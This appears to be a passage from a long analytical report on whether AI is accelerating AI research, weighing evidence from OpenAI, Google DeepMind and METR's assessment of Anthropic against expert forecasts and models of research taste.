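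The number of experiments is a more relevant measure. In August, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran more per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and within a week the model's allocation of chips for reinforcement learning fell by 59 percent. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity, which suggests that researchers had more experiments waiting than computers to run them on. If so, agents that prepare experiments faster would mostly lengthen the queue, unless they also helped people choose better experiments or run them with less computing.

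### How often agents finish a task

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. November figures show that in October agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. A system that can finish about a third of day-long tasks alone is useful but needs supervision. In the six months before the September report, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

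Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. AlphaEvolve has produced excellent low-level code of a related kind, but unlike an agent given one request by a researcher, it had an evaluator that could time every variant, and it could fail many times before finding a good one.

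The overall success rates depend partly on which tasks people give the agents. Suppose agents always succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of serving code tasks. If a fifth of the requests are for monitoring and the rest are for serving code, the average is about 36 percent. If monitoring rises to three-fifths, the average rises to about 57 percent, although the agents have not improved. OpenAI's September data showed a shift toward monitoring. But researchers also gave agents more complex work as the year went on, which would pull the average down. The doubling since March probably reflects a real improvement, but its size is uncertain.

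The measurements also introduce some error. For the September report, an AI system read the records of the agents' work, decided whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Those could easily be the cases in which research taste matters most, because the value of an exploratory analysis, unlike the success of a bug fix, may stay doubtful for months.

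In November OpenAI sorted its measurements into inputs, process and outputs. Two of the outputs, lines of code changed and the number of experiments, still measure activity. Another is an index of the models' overall capability, which is the most relevant kind of measure here because machines could do a great deal of AI research without making the models improve any faster.

### Steady growth at Google DeepMind

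Google DeepMind published a comparison of this kind in October 2026, in its safety report on the model Gemini 4 Argon. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. People still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to about 88 percent of changes.

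Yet the company found no significant speed-up, and its internal capability index kept rising at a steady rate, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Argon scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organizational investment. If writing code had been the main limit on Gemini's progress, a change this large in who writes it should have made the index rise faster. Either something else limits progress, or supervising the agents takes up much of the time they save.

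In an interview on November 29, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The laboratory had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18.

His statement and the October report can both be true. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors, which is close to the loose definition that Conitzer's working group discussed. Such help can be essential to progress without speeding it up. Suppose AI lets a laboratory do 50 percent more research while the remaining improvements become 50 percent harder to find. Progress continues at the old rate, since 1.5 / 1.5 = 1, but without AI it would have fallen to two-thirds of that rate. The index would rise in a straight line, and the laboratory's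 chief could fairly credit AI with a third of the progress. Frequent releases are also compatible with a steady index, because a company can release the same progress in smaller steps.

The two accounts differ on causes. Google DeepMind's report attributed Argon's unusually good score to computing power and investment, and Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Kavukcuoglu gave AI a large share of the credit for the recent gains. The report is based on a measured index and is the better evidence for the period it covers, but that period ended before most of the Gemini 4 releases.

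### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR found a much larger change at Anthropic. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings in detail.

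The published case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

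The result also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding the unreleased models makes this explanation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A single jump would mean that AI had helped once, without starting a chain like Good's. Even with the unreleased models included, one year of faster progress can't establish that the rate keeps rising.

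METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies the rate by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives 1.7. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers in place of 2, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

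People also remain central to AI research at Anthropic. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers there described "signs of life".

Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. This includes details of possible bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the most direct measure of whether research has sped up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. METR took no money for the work, but it used Anthropic's models for free. It disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions. METR's account is still more credible than a company's description of itself,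 because METR is an outside group that has seen the data.

Anthropic's public estimate had been lower. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

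### How much faster the researchers would have to be

A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in the amount of research work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because laboratories use more computing power for training and because better algorithms make that power go further. If each supplied half of the earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve x times as fast, where

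0.5 + 0.5x = 2

so x is 3. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the progress, x is 2.5. Allowing for uncertainty about the doubling itself, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output grows with the square root of the work. Tripling the pace of improvement then takes nine times the work, and doubling it takes four times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner at the higher pace, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds a surprisingly close match.

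The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because changing one assumption can greatly change the calculated figure. If research output grew only with the cube root of the work, tripling output would take 27 times as much work. The employees' figure is also uncertain. In a survey of technical workers published in May, METR (2026) distinguished speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, from value, meaning how much more useful work people get done. Respondents reported gains of about 3 times in speed but only 1.4 to 2 times in value. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days but that the project didn't need. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its risk report of February 2026, METR (2026) objected that the small sample and the framing of the questions made the answers weak evidence.

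### The missing control group

To measure how much AI speeds up a laboratory, we would need an identical laboratory without AI. None exists, so each company compares itself with its own past. But much else changed over the same period, including staff, data, methods and computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, a major alternative explanation, did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It also acknowledges that other factors probably contributed in late 2025 and that the earlier rate may have been unusually slow, so a return to normal would look like a speed-up.

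METR studied how much AI helps software developers by letting them use it on some randomly chosen tasks and not on others. This method became less reliable as AI improved, because some developers no longer wanted to work without it and either stayed out of the study or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. METR (2026) concluded in February that its estimate of the benefit was therefore probably too low, and noted that lower pay may also have discouraged some developers from taking part. A laboratory competing with others has even less reason to run such an experiment by making half its staff work without agents.

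OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate and pick those they expect agents to do well, so the 46 percent success rate applies to those tasks and not to AI research as a whole. Even if agents finished every delegated task perfectly, the work that people kept would still limit how fast research could go, as in the bottleneck calculation.

A team can also test more ideas without finding more good ones. In a discussion of an essay by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa on Anthropic's coding figures, one commenter says their team can now test product ideas more quickly and cheaply but finds good ones about as often as before. That is one team's experience, but one couldn't tell such a team from a more inventive one using any of the published counts of tokens, workdays or code changes. A better measure would be how many changes were kept in the next model and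 how much each one improved it for the same amount of computing.

### Work without an answer key

The indexes leave out most of the work that has no right answer. Epoch AI looked for faster progress across several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check automatically. Anthropic's index could therefore double while research taste improves much more slowly.

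Models also seem to do less well on real work than benchmarks predict. Many forecasts use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with internal data from two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Naam also finds that these ratios are growing, which would mean that benchmarks overstate the rate of progress too. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Some of the difference must come from the tasks themselves, because requests from colleagues are often less precise than benchmark tasks.

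METR has begun to test judgment directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests of public models. Scores on checkable tasks continued to improve exponentially. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that require judgment. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's researchers found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful.

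The second result matters more for recursive improvement. A new evaluation is itself a creative design, since it has to be original enough to reveal something existing tests miss and sound enough for people to rely on. Laboratories also use evaluations to decide which changes to keep, so agents that can't design a useful one still depend on people for that step. However, METR tested only public models, and the companies use stronger ones internally.

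## Forecasts and expert opinion

METR's data on Anthropic end in October 2026, and most of the models used in the experiments involving people have since been replaced. We depend on forecasts for anything later. AI researchers have answered survey questions about creative tasks since 2016, so we can now check some of their answers.

### Songs, novels and theorems

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of managing particular tasks. The combined answers were about 2027 for composing a US Top 40 song and 2049 for writing a *New York Times* bestseller. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2,778 researchers answered similar questions. According to the survey's preprint, they expected at least an even chance that by 2028 machines could produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. They thought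 only four of 39 tasks would take more than ten years. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists those four, and the bestseller is not among them. Its expected date had therefore moved from 2049 to 2033 or earlier.

Progress in songwriting roughly matches the forecasts. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, topped *Billboard*'s chart of country downloads. A song can top that chart with a few thousand sales, so this is a much smaller feat than a Top 40 hit. Another AI singer, Xania Monet, had recently reached a *Billboard* radio chart, but a person, Telisha Jones, wrote the lyrics. For fiction, the best controlled evidence is the experiment in which expert readers preferred passages by specially trained models. Those passages had at most 450 words, whereas a novel has to stay coherent for perhaps 80,000.

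Neither writing a bestseller nor writing a song that passes for a popular musician's latest tests originality very well. Book buyers may like a familiar formula, and a song that imitates a musician's existing style is by definition not a new kind of song.

The four slow tasks included proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, which the researchers expected to take 22 years, and solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, which they expected to take 27. Machines did both by 2026. The researchers expected a bestselling novel at least 12 years before an important theorem, but the celebrated machine results of 2026 are proofs rather than novels. Perhaps they ranked the tasks by how hard people find them and gave too little weight to whether a computer could check the result.

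The surveys were also unstable. AI Impacts found that the expected date for human-level AI moved one to five decades earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. Wording made an even larger difference. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that the 2023 survey's median date was 2047 when the question was when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 when it was when they could do every job. Since jobs consist of tasks, people who had thought the matter through should not have given answers 69 years apart.

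### How well forecasters have done

*AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

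Todd, a writer on AI, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He forecast a score of 23 percent on a programming benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 53 percent a year early.

Almost nobody foresaw AI's results on open mathematical problems. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium problems. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027.

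One of his explanations is that he misread how scores grow. Suppose a model scores 2 percent on a benchmark and 4 percent six months later. A forecaster who expects another 2 points every six months predicts 10 percent two years after the first score. If the score keeps doubling instead, it will be 32 percent by then.

Todd's conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the number of missed forecasts. Mathematics, programming and long software tasks all improved with the same general speed-up, so missing all three is closer to one mistake than three. Todd also scored the forecasts in October, when those for the end of 2026 could already be proved too low, if models had passed them, but could not yet be proved too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading companies may turn out to be too high.

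AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of the loudest public predictions, gives company leaders a worse record. By September, only one of its five settled forecasts had come true, the one predicting a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failed forecasts came from people who run AI companies. But the tracker counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic. One failed forecast was that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, and by September 2026 AI was doing most of the work on most code changes at Google DeepMind.

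### From benchmarks to originality

Nearly all the settled forecasts concern benchmarks, revenue or other things that are easy to count, and none of the ones that Todd reports was about how original a machine's designs would be. They are therefore weak evidence that people who doubt machine creativity will be wrong too.

Todd had expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small. Models were close to a perfect score on FrontierMath in September, and an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem appeared the same month. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for much of the year's work, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), but the answers were new.

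This seriously weakens the view that benchmark skill is only exam technique. It doesn't extend to chairs and novels, because a solution to an open problem in mathematics can still be checked. Checkability seems to matter a great deal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models can handle software tasks about 20 times as long as METR's usual tasks when the results are easy and cheap to verify. The author had expected a factor of only about four. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated the pace of progress on checkable work in particular.

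AI models have not simply become more original as their benchmark scores have risen. Between 2023 and 2026, scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply, but models from different companies gave increasingly similar answers when asked for uses of an object. A forecaster who extended that trend would expect better models to give less varied answers, though a change in training could reverse it.

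The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes the optimistic case in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Extrapolating from progress in fields where results can be checked, he expects machines to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best experts in every field by 2030. The first prediction is plausible because much of AI research ends in a measurable result. The second depends on those machine researchers finding a way to train systems for work that has no such result. Forecasts that could be scored on this point would help, such as a forecast of the year when a model's web pages for different clients will vary as much as those of human designers.

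### Google DeepMind's timelines and Klainerman's doubts

In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg. By this he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. His forecast has hardly changed since around 2000, when he predicted AGI for the late 2020s by comparing the growth of computing power with the number of operations the brain performs. The AI Futures Project calls that method's record surprisingly good. Minimal AGI is the lowest of Chalmers's three levels. Because typical people don't design outstanding engines, surpassing humans in creative design would take at least the next level.

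Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, sets a more demanding standard than Legg does. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years, sooner than he previously expected.

Legg also co-wrote Google DeepMind's report on superintelligence, which gives no date for its arrival. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes beyond AGI: larger systems of the present kind, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. Part of their case requires no new ideas. Each year, chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together these multiply to about 11 times a year, which they round down to ten. They also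 estimate that the cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a run with 10,000 agents that costs $10 million today would cost about $2,400 in six years. A furniture maker could then afford a search on the scale of the Navier–Stokes work, but would still need a way to judge which chairs are good. The researchers allow that progress could instead reach its limits by the end of the decade.

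Klainerman expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will still make the major improvements in AI that need new ideas or a fundamental change in design. One of his reasons is that no score would lead a machine to a new concept. Another is that the published work used for training records an idea after somebody has put it into words, and leaves out the mental pictures and false starts that led to it. Einstein told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. Klainerman adds that taste, ambition and bodily experience shape which questions people think are worth asking.

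The argument about training material is strong against systems that only imitate, but weaker against a system that also learns from its own failed attempts, because such attempts are what the published record lacks. His forecast is also hard to score, since "foreseeable" has no date and people can disagree about which ideas are major. Even if the forecast is correct, AI progress may not slow much if machines make the many small improvements while people supply the occasional large idea.

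Hassabis and Legg work for a company that gains investment, customers and recruits if people believe AGI is near. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that in September the company said AGI is close and opened an institute to study what follows. The company's interest is a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but not to assume the opposite. Legg held his view long before there was much money in it, and company leaders have lately been closer to the truth than most outsiders. They also see unreleased models. Klainerman has a stake too, because he is defending the profession he has spent his life in.

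### The 1911 test

Klainerman asks what gradient could lead a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Hassabis's proposed "Einstein Test" would check whether a system that had learned only what people knew in 1911 could derive the theory, which Einstein completed in 1915.

Much of the material for general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had realized in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly from Newton's predictions. A system's attempt to derive the theory could be graded quite exactly. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 0.83 seconds of arc, while the finished theory gives about 1.75. A system that only rearranged the physics of 1911 would probably get 0.83.

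The test gets around the lack of a score for new concepts because the value of the discovery is already known. A machine that passed would have made only a P-creative discovery in Boden's terms, but one that was transformational when a person first made it. Passing would be strong evidence against the claim that training on human text confines a machine to what people have already thought.

Running the test fairly is harder. Old books come with modern introductions, and a single scanned textbook with the wrong date could reveal the answer. The wording of the question matters too, since asking for a theory in which mass curves space would reveal the main idea. Einstein also had to decide for himself that gravity was the problem to work on.

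Date-limited models exist. In December 2025 a team that included the economist Hans-Joachim Voth of the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of models trained from scratch on old texts, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The 1913 model could not identify Adolf Hitler, which suggests that the cutoff largely works, and its training text ends two years before general relativity. But the team built these models to help historians study how people used to think. The models are also small, with four billion parameters and about 80 billion tokens of training text. Qwen3, a modern family with a similar architecture, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 450 times as many. If Ranke-4B failed to derive general relativity, we couldn't tell whether it lacked imagination or had too little training text.

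A milder version of Hassabis's test limits what a system may look up, but not what it learned in training. IdeaTaste used this approach, comparing agents' proposals with papers that appeared after the cutoff date for the agents' reading. Its test has thousands of answers, while the only answer to Hassabis's is general relativity, but few of those papers, if any, will be as important.

### Research taste in a forecasting model

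The AI Futures Project has tried to quantify research taste. Its forecasting model divides an AI researcher's work into coding, which speeds up experiments, and taste, which gets more out of each experiment. Taste here covers setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

In the model, taste multiplies how much a researcher learns from each experiment. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, raised his estimate of the gap in taste between a company's median researcher and its best from 3.7 to 4. With a gap of 4, the best researcher learns as much from 10 experiments as the median one does from 40. The model places the best researcher three standard deviations above the median. The forecasters' estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves range from 2.3 to 3 standard deviations per year at the 2025 pace of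 progress. At that pace, AI would take between 12 and 16 months to go from the median researcher's level to the best's, and less if progress speeds up.

The same formula can be extended to a machine with better taste than any researcher who has ever existed. At nine standard deviations above the median, the machine would get 4³, or 64, times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. Nobody knows whether the effect of taste keeps growing at this rate so far above the median. The formula also has no separate term for ideas that make the old experiments irrelevant.

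*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) provides some direct evidence about taste in experiments. It gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent always ran them, so coding skill could not affect the comparison. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less compute (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This contrasts sharply with the weak proposals in IdeaTaste, possibly because of who chose the problem. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of taste, but fixed the problem in every task.

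The leading models' advantage, measured by computing saved, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Measured by final score, it has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of a speed-up. Both can be true if scores flatten late in a run, because a slightly better score then corresponds to a large saving in computing.

In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues extended the recent trend in taste in a straight line. This put the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", one a company would prefer to the best human team, between July and September 2027. Their other methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer at under 4 percent. In December 2025 they had pushed back their dates for automated coding by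 three to five years, mostly because they had changed the model. Their broad picture has held up better than these swings suggest. By their own grading, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario. They also want companies to pause frontier development, so they too have a stake in how urgent the forecast looks.

The weakest part of the model for creative design is the step from AI research to everything else, which the forecasters call very rough. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one relevant assumption by dividing taste into two kinds of judgment. The first is judging which small-scale results will hold up in a large training run, which a laboratory can check. The second is judging whether a better score means a better system in real use, which is much harder to check and closer to what a chair designer needs. If both improve by three standard deviations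 a year, the forecast date for AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029. The delay is only 20 months because gains elsewhere in the model compound. However, the slower rate is an assumption, and no one has yet measured how fast that kind of judgment improves.
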